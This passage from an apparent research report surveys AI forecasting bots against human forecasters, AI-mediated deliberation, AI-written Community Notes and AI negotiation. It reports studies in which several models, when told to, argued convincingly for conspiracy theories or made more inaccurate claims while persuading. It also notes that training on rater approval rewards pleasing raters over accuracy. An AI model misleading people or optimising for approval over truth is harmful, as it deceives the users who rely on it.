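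Another objection is that entrants may simply copy the market's forecast. Entrants in ForecastBench's main table see the market price for each market question, which amounts to a crowd's forecast. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, checked whether any entrant did better than the price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did reliably worse, and none did reliably better after Dominus adjusted for the number of tests.

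Two entrants, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, came out ahead on an ordinary statistical test. With so many entrants, about two would do so by chance alone. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so the evidence for them is stronger than if they had been picked only because they ranked highest.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this objection does not show that AI is behind people. But much of everyone's score on market questions may come from the crowd. On the 100-point scale, an entrant who submitted only the market price would have scored about 71 on these questions in August. The institute's simple models scored 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Those models had no access to news, so a full forecasting system should lose less without the price. Still, a government trying to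 forecast whether a rival will break an AI treaty may have no market to consult.

The institute told Dominus that entrants in the main table may use search and other tools, so it measures them against the market price on the day the forecast is due. This is a stricter standard than the price in the prompt, which is ten days older. Dominus also credits the institute with disclosing all of these effects first, and directs the criticism at people who repeat the headline number without mentioning them.

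Good Judgment also supports its case with a Financial Times test on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI forecaster only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. One correct forecast at 100% is weak evidence of skill, since someone who is always overconfident will often look good too.

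### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus' contests avoid some of these problems, because people and bots answer the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters chosen for their records answered 99 questions that the bots also faced. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on a different set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the selection. It then combined each group's forecasts on each question, usually by taking the median.

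The score depends on how much probability each side gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots forecast 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. A score of zero is a tie. The table's third column gives the average score over a season as a rough percentage.

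| Contest | Bots' average score | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, against professionals | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
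| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The bots lost ground in the first half of 2025 but had nearly caught up by the next comparison, in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer result, meaning two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this big about 94% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the contest could easily have missed a real advantage of a few per cent for either side.

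Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and by summer four did. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held first place and five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but considers the Cup closer to an exhibition than a strict test.

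Cup rankings involve a lot of luck. Alexander found in July that only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the summer top ten at that point, and that one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. Rankings also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. One of Metaculus' own simple bots finished the spring Cup ahead of 97% of the 1,130 people who entered, but ranked only 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

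The sources disagree about whether AI or people forecast better. Good Judgment says its superforecasters do, and in July it cited Metaculus' statement that professionals led "by a large margin". The 2026 contests have since made that statement out of date. Wilson puts professionals ahead, but by too little to be meaningful. The Forecasting Research Institute calls it a likely tie. In July Alexander guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else, but by November he wrote that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions.

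On the questions in these contests, the best reading is that AI and human forecasters are tied. A lead of a point or two for either side matters little for the strategy of speeding up such tools, because the larger change is in price and speed. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while the FutureSearch answer took five minutes. People can also use AI to improve their own forecasts. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant, built on what is now an old model, made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

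### How much specialised work gains

General models are close behind specialised forecasting systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the gap at about six months in November and expected ordinary models to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. Such estimates are rare but useful here because they suggest how much time people gain by working on one use of AI instead of waiting for the next general model. However, Alexander mentions the figure only in passing, without data or a method.

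Metaculus gives more detail on how it reached an earlier estimate that the best bots were nine months ahead of simple ones. In its autumn 2025 contest, the five best bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each entrant with all the others. Simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. Dividing the gap by that monthly gain gives a lead of 5.6 to 12 months.

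That estimate also has weaknesses. Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing who had won, so part of their lead was probably luck. The simple bot also had a news search and combined five runs, so the comparison doesn't measure what those basic steps add. Alexander reported in July that several people in the field thought nine months was too low.

Other figures from Metaculus suggest that scaffolding has become more important. Its best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Part of the drop may be due to the models, because the simple bot ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best outside entrants who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4. In May 2026 Metaculus extended the trend for simple bots and expected them to overtake the professionals around June 2027. If the specialised bots drew level with the professionals in the spring or summer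 of 2026, they are about a year ahead of the simple bots.

A lead of six months to a year is therefore plausible, though the six-month figure has the least evidence behind it. General models can already make usable forecasts, so a specialised tool would only make forecasts somewhat more accurate during that period. This means the tool would remove a much smaller fraction of the risk than forecasting as a whole might.

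The lead can last longer than one generation of models, since a developer can put each new model into the same scaffolding. It also takes few resources to get. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, and some of the top ten in autumn 2025 took less than 40 hours to build. Developers can go further by training a model on past questions with known answers. Metaculus cites several cases where this made a small model perform almost as well as much larger ones.

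### What these scores leave open

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. The institute is working on a better measurement.

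Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. A serious AI accident might be more likely in the year after a government passes a strict safety law than in other years, because governments tend to pass such laws when AI is already causing trouble. The law could still reduce accidents. To find its effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that are alike in everything except the law.

An AI system could try to do this by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for software. Checking the result is harder, since nobody can rerun history without the law. The institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. This will show whether AI can tell causes from coincidences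 in a game, though politics may be different.

Long-range forecasts are difficult to check because their outcomes won't be known for years. All the questions in Metaculus' spring contest had answers by May 2026, but nobody can score the forecast about colds until 2040. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar numbers for it, but that is only weak evidence that the forecast is accurate, because systems that run on similar models and read the same websites can make the same mistakes.

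Alexander also asked both systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty that slows AI and uses cryptography to verify what data centres are doing. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's political allies are putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that these systems are not good at this kind of question. He admits that this looks bad in an article about other people's reluctance to trust AI forecasters. He may be right, but his response suggests that even a sympathetic user can easily dismiss an unwelcome forecast. Such a forecast can also affect the outcome, because officials who believe that a treaty has a 1% chance may not try for one.

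Good and bad forecasters get nearly the same score on rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second is wrong by a factor of ten, which could decide whether a government acts. Yet their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. It would take about 2,000 independent questions of this kind to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. No such set exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so users can judge forecasters only by their average scores on everyday questions.

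Forecasts about AI have been poor. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same error across 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters were among the furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

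The usual method of forecasting may contribute to this. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells the model to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for forecasting elections and riots, but not a technology that is speeding up. According to Alexander, some experts dispute that AI is a special case. If it is, matching superforecasters is a low standard for a tool whose backers mainly want warnings about AI, and users would do better to give specialists' views more weight.

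It is also uncertain how far AI forecasters can improve. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think that much of geopolitics is random and that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. De Neufville sees more room for improvement, because some of the bots' faults are mundane, such as failing to load web pages that a person can read, and because they can do far more research than a human. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle the question, since AI would be well ahead of people by then if the trend continued.

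### Scenario planning and public information

A probability alone is often little help to decision-makers. De Neufville points out that they also need to know why something is likely and what would change that likelihood. Scenario planning is meant to provide this information. Planners write several accounts of how events might unfold, then ask which of today's decisions would work in all of them. A language model can draft these accounts in minutes and revise them when a minister asks about a different assumption.

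Scenarios can't be given Brier scores, because they describe what could happen rather than predict what will. A tester could check whether a tool's scenarios covered what later occurred, but the tool could pass by producing hundreds of them. Testing whether planners who used the tool made better decisions would be more useful, but it would take years and require a comparison group.

Automating scenario exercises could also remove part of their value. Harford argues that a good exercise is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through an uncertain future together. He cites research by Tetlock and others that found taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who only read the finished report would miss these benefits. A tool that questions the participants, or argues for possibilities they have ignored, would keep more of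 the benefits than one that writes the report for them.

Analysis of public information is closer to what forecasting bots already do. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The same methods could search planning applications, customs records and company accounts for signs that somebody is building a large data centre, which would help governments watch for a secret AI project.

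People can check the sources behind anything such a system reports, but they cannot easily find out what it missed, because whoever hid the data centre will not confirm that it exists. Developers could test the system on cases that have since come to light, but a recent model's training data may include them, and Metaculus cites research showing that telling a model to ignore information from its training does not work. A fairer test would use a model whose training ended before the secret came out and give it only documents that were public at the time. Another would be for a government to score the system against secret sites that the government already knows about.

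## Tools for shared deliberation and fact-checking

Later events can show whether a forecast was right, but not whether a group was right to recommend lowering the voting age. Researchers who test deliberation tools therefore usually measure whether people agree with the result and like it, and only a few have measured whether groups make better decisions. In fact-checking, there is often a true answer, but many readers distrust whoever announces it.

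One reason to use AI for deliberation is speed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American doctors, patients and their advocates rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the resulting ten-variable formula, but the process took 20 years. A public consultation on how to govern advanced AI would have to be much faster.

### From private opinions to a group statement

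Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to do the job of a human "caucus mediator", who talks to each person privately before proposing something they might all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on groups of about five people.

Each person first spends five minutes writing a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to privatise the National Health Service. One model drafts many group statements that combine these opinions in different ways. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The predictions give a rough idea of which drafts would please one side and which ones most people could accept.

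The software then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best. Members rank these themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The models use the criticisms to draft new versions, the group votes again, and members choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule counts everyone equally and stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It uses only the order of people's preferences, so people gain little by exaggerating how strongly they feel. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their effects, the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the statements.

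Other software maps participants' views directly. On Pol.is, participants vote on one another's short statements, and the program groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. This works with far more people but makes little use of the reasons they give.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform. In one, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They offered the mediators a generous bonus for writing the statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though people still agreed with them more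 after the researchers adjusted for length.

The researchers measured division by the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, with a larger gap meaning less division. A group split three to two has a gap of 20 percentage points, and a group split four to one has a gap of 60. The average gap was about eight points larger after mediation. In the first of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

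Another 75 groups only read and rated one another's opinions, and their agreement did not change, so seeing other views was not enough. Groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation itself, with AI making it quick and cheap. Despite this convergence, participants said in 60% of rounds that their view had stayed the same.

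Although the system was built to win approval, it did not simply side with the majority. People with minority views made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. People's own views still moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly replicated the main result with a better sample, though the same team ran it. It left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. The Habermas Machine also does not check facts, so a misinformed group can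 agree on a misinformed statement. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help small groups find wording they accept, but it did not test whether they reached better conclusions.

The system used a version of Chinchilla, already an old model in 2024, that was specially trained for this task. It still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions. Specialised training therefore gave an advantage at the time, although much stronger general models have appeared since.

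### Objections and larger consultations

Several critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". This answers part of the objection, but a system that rewards endorsement could still favour a vague statement over one that sets out the hard choice, which a government needs to see when deciding whether to halt a training run.

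Mediation through private messages also means that participants never meet, so they miss nonverbal cues and the chance to form relationships, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. *Computation and Deliberation*, a *Communications of the ACM* commentary on the *Science* paper, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, so some people may refuse to take part.

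Human attention is the main limit on scaling up deliberation. A modern model could read a thousand opinions at once, but the experiments used groups of no more than five. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), which prepares a large set of contributions from French citizens for analysis, describes such controlled set-ups as hard to extend to real consultations. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it gives them AI representatives that deliberate for them. This saves time, but in the Habermas Machine experiment, the people who deliberated moved closer together in their own views. If only the representatives take part, they may reach an agreement that the people they represent have no reason to support.

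Governments and universities already run large deliberations online. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites a 2024 Taiwanese citizens' assembly on using AI to improve information integrity, and a national deliberation on AI policy organised by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. These events show that the format is practical, but organisers would have to run some groups without the software to learn what it adds.

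### Whether groups decide better

Two experiments did measure decisions, with a task called a "hidden profile". Each member of a group gets only some of the facts. The individual shares point to the wrong answer, or to different answers, but all the facts together point to the right one. Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. The best city scored 6 on the full set of facts and the runner-up scored 2, but the facts given to each member favoured the runner-up. In some groups, GPT-4o acted as a facilitator, posting a message every 90 seconds to encourage people to contribute and to keep track of the pros and cons. These groups shared more information than groups with no facilitator, but their decisions were not significantly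 better. Human facilitators did not significantly improve decisions either.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, found a clear improvement when GPT-5 facilitated discussions. In it, 138 groups of three people each made a hiring decision. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or arguing for a neglected candidate. It intervened only if the best response scored above 70, and it did not know who the best candidate was. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. This rose to 26 of 46 (56.5%) when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately.

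The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because there were only 46 groups per condition. Córdova and colleagues also counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether or not they chose the best candidate, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. However, groups that received shared messages revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7), so information sharing probably played some part.

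It is unclear whether the later facilitator succeeded because it used a stronger model, chose when to intervene, challenged early agreement or worked with smaller groups. Both tasks had a right answer that the experimenters knew, so the results are better evidence about the quality of decisions than approval ratings are. But a cabinet discussing an AI treaty may need crucial facts that none of its members has.

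### Notes that opposed raters accept

Community Notes, on the social network X, deals with distrust of fact-checkers by leaving the verdict to users. Volunteers propose short notes, with sources, to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings without asking about politics, though in practice the viewpoints line up well with left and right. In simplified form, it then looks for the numbers that best fit

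rating ≈ rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Only the note's helpfulness counts in deciding whether to show it. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. For simplicity, assume that all raters are equally generous and that a rating of "helpful" counts as 1.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Slant | Helpfulness |
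|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 10% | 78% | −0.425 | 0.525 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.70 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to slant, so with a cut-off of 0.6, for example, only Note B would appear. The real algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

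This method selects for agreement rather than accuracy, so a true note that one side rejects stays hidden. The record on accuracy is still encouraging. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which 97% of sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were judged entirely accurate. They also cite one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Both studies are about notes in general, not AI-written ones.

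### AI note writers

In September 2025 X began to let AI systems propose Community Notes. Only humans rate the notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended a few months earlier. An AI writer has to pass quality checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its notes, and the number it may propose each day depends on how raters respond.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that helpful notes per day rose by 86% over the following year. In June 2026 a single AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. It used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that are doing badly. Among posts with a successful note, 42% had notes only from AI. Some of those posts would otherwise have had no note, but volunteers might have written notes on others, so these figures do not show how much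 coverage AI added.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a more careful comparison using an AI note writer they had built. Over three months it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. Since a note needs support from both sides, the average advantage overstates how useful the AI notes are.

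X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The gap arose partly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker looked only at people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher on helpfulness. The difference in how many notes would have qualified to appear was not statistically significant.

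The Community Writer's developers train one of its models on what raters found helpful in the past. Those ratings substitute for ground truth where no independent answer exists, but training on them teaches the model to satisfy raters. If raters on both sides share a mistake, the training does not reward the Community Writer for correcting it.

### Making deception easier to catch

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) extends this approach from one social network to most of what people read. It proposes five tools, which also appear in Forethought's 2026 series:

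- Notes on any web page, with AI predicting which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful. The notes could appear before anyone has rated them, with readers' reactions as a later check.
- Marking of rhetoric, such as loaded language, selective quotation and citations that do not support the claim. Writers could run it on their own drafts.
- Reliability records, which would sort a public figure's past statements into facts, predictions and promises, then score how each kind turned out.
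- Tests of AI honesty. One would swap the company or ideology in an otherwise identical question to see whether the model favours its developer. Another would score a "pedantic mode", in which no statement should be even ambiguously false.
- Tracing of where claims come from, back through each citation to the original data, with warnings about sources that only cite one another.

The theory behind these tools is that people are dishonest partly because dishonesty has few consequences. A pundit who makes a bold, wrong prediction can simply make another. In the simplest model, a misleading claim is worth making when its benefit to the speaker is greater than the chance of exposure times the harm exposure would do them. If that harm is five times the benefit, deception stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes 20%. Tools that raise the chance above that level would make people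 more honest even about claims that nobody checks, because they could not tell in advance which claims would be checked.

How much exposure hurts someone depends on their audience, however. A politician whose supporters do not mind falsehoods loses little when a tool reveals one. Forethought recognises that unreliable people would attack the ratings and might build rival trackers, and that some would sue. Scoring could also lead people to protect a good record by saying nothing interesting or by deleting old mistakes, so Forethought would track both habits.

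Some uses are too expensive for now. Forethought guesses that checking a social media post and writing a note would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Marking rhetoric in what one person reads costs more. An hour's reading might be 30 pages of 20 sentences, and five model calls of 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per sentence would use 3 million tokens. That would cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. Prices have been falling fast, so the harder questions for Forethought are whether people will use these tools and trust the good ones rather than the misleading ones.

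### Whether AI persuades better with the truth

Such tools would work better if AI were more convincing when arguing for true claims than for false ones. Finnveden's 2024 article for Forethought calls this "asymmetric persuasion" and defines it by comparing how well an AI can convince people of true things with how well it can convince them of anything. If true claims have a large advantage, more persuasive AI should make people better informed on balance, but if they have none, it helps whoever uses it most.

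Finnveden noted an early test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He thought this advantage might not last, because a developer can easily measure whether somebody changed their mind, but not whether the new belief is true. As one remedy, he suggested having AI break its arguments into pieces that people can spot-check, so that they can safely distrust claims without such support.

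The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. But it also made the models less accurate; for one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

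The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to invent information became no more convincing, and inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models that make more claims persuade more people and also make more inaccurate claims. These conversations were about political positions, which are mostly neither true nor false, so they are only indirect evidence about asymmetric persuasion.

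In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | AI argued for the conspiracy | AI argued against it |
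|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI was not told to be truthful, neither side of the argument had a consistent advantage. But large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy. In the first experiment, 16% of people then moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the conspiracy. A correction straight after the conversation more than reversed the increase in false belief.

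A developer can create the asymmetry that Finnveden wanted. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to persuade people of conspiracy theories by about two thirds and left its ability to refute them largely intact. When instructed to mislead people, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories instead, so belief in them fell by 14 points. But the other three leading models followed the instruction in at least 88% of conversations, and anyone who controls a model can leave the safeguard out.

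The accurate version of GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracies a little by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A tool that checks claims one at a time would miss this, which is a good reason to also develop tools that mark rhetoric.

Costello and colleagues also found some support for Forethought's theory of honesty. After an AI argued against a conspiracy, the share of participants who said they would publicly post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After an AI argued for one, that share rose by less than nine points with every model. People seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, possibly to protect their reputations. However, the study measured stated intentions about practice posts rather than real posts.

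People can also learn which AI to trust, but only if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five with an AI. In one experiment, the AI was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all four, and on the fifth it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of. Students who saw the right answer after each conversation gave in to the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, students gave in to the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

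Jones and colleagues measured whether people ended up with correct answers, which most persuasion studies do not measure. Their result suggests that reliability records could be most useful in politics and strategy, where a minister who takes an AI's advice may wait years to learn whether it was right.

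## Tools for negotiation, arbitration and monitoring

People often fail to reach agreements that would leave everyone better off, and war is the most destructive example. In his 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight, since war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each 10, and the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning. The stronger state can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, and the weaker one 20 − 10 = 10. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both.

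Fearon gave two main reasons why states miss such a split. One is private information. If the weaker state has secret weapons and puts its chance of winning at 45%, it will want at least 35. The stronger state still wants 70, so together they want more than the 100 there is to divide. The weaker state could announce its strength, but its rival may not believe it, because every state has a reason to exaggerate.

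The other reason is that states may not trust each other's promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both reasons create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that distrust is the bigger problem. A country close to superintelligence might promise to share the benefits, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards.

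Because bargaining also takes time and money, many small deals are never attempted. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

Each obstacle calls for a different tool. Cheap AI negotiators lower the cost of bargaining, and matchmaking software (Forethought calls it "background networking") helps people find others to make deals with. A mediator that hears both sides in confidence can look for a deal without revealing their secrets. When people distrust each other's promises, monitoring can show whether each side is keeping them, and arbitration can settle disputes over whether they were broken. Monitoring cannot force a government to comply, so it helps only if it detects cheating early enough for others to respond.

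### Delegates and mediators

Forethought describes automated negotiation in which an AI "delegate" bargains for each side. The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its client about important points they leave unclear, and works out what the client wants. It later brings the client a neutral mediator's proposals and explains the trade-offs. 80,000 Hours suggests that such tools might simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before proposing anything.

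The search is most useful when the two sides care about different things. Suppose two AI companies are negotiating a pause and disagree about when it should start and what inspectors may see. Out of 100 points, the first company gives 80 to the start date and 20 to the inspection terms, and the second does the reverse. Each gets 50 points if they split the difference on both issues, but 80 if each gets its way on the issue it cares about more. Negotiators can miss such trades because each company may hide what it wants most to keep the other from demanding more in return.

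An AI delegate that never lies can still negotiate well against a person who exaggerates. It can withhold information, and over thousands of deals it can earn a reputation for honesty that few individuals have the chance to build.

### Why honesty has a price

The two sides may also try to mislead the mediator. A seller who would accept $50 has a reason to claim that the item is worth $300 to them, if that leads to a higher price. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. Ideal rules would meet four conditions:

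- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.
- The two trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rules can meet all four if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible. When only a few values are possible, rules can sometimes meet all four, but not always.

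An example adapted from Manea and Maskin's *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* shows why. A seller has an item that is worth $50 or $300 to the seller and $100 or $400 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. They should trade unless the seller's value is $300 and the buyer's is $100.

A $100 buyer gets the item half the time, so will pay at most $50 on average. A $400 buyer who pretended to be a $100 buyer would also get it half the time for an average payment of $50, and so gain 200 − 50 = $150. The rules must let an honest $400 buyer gain at least as much. That buyer always gets the item, so the mediator can charge at most 400 − 150 = $250. The mediator can therefore collect at most $150 on average across the two kinds of buyer.

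A $300 seller sells half the time and needs at least $150 on average. A $50 seller posing as a $300 seller would receive that $150 and give up the item half the time, for a gain of $150 − $25 = $125. An honest $50 seller always sells, so the mediator must pay them at least $50 + $125 = $175 to match that gain. The mediator must therefore pay at least $162.50 on average across the two kinds of seller, which is $12.50 more than it can collect.

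The mediator can close this gap by letting some worthwhile trades fail. Here the best rules let a $100 buyer and a $50 seller trade only 80% of the time, which makes lying less tempting. Because that trade is worth only $50, the expected gain from trading falls by just 2%, from $125 to $122.50.

More is lost when each side's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best rules then produce a trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's. Simple bargaining can achieve the same result if both sides name a price and trade at the average whenever the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the item at $40 will ask for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer about $48, so they miss a deal worth $20. In total, 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders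 still get 84% of the possible gains.

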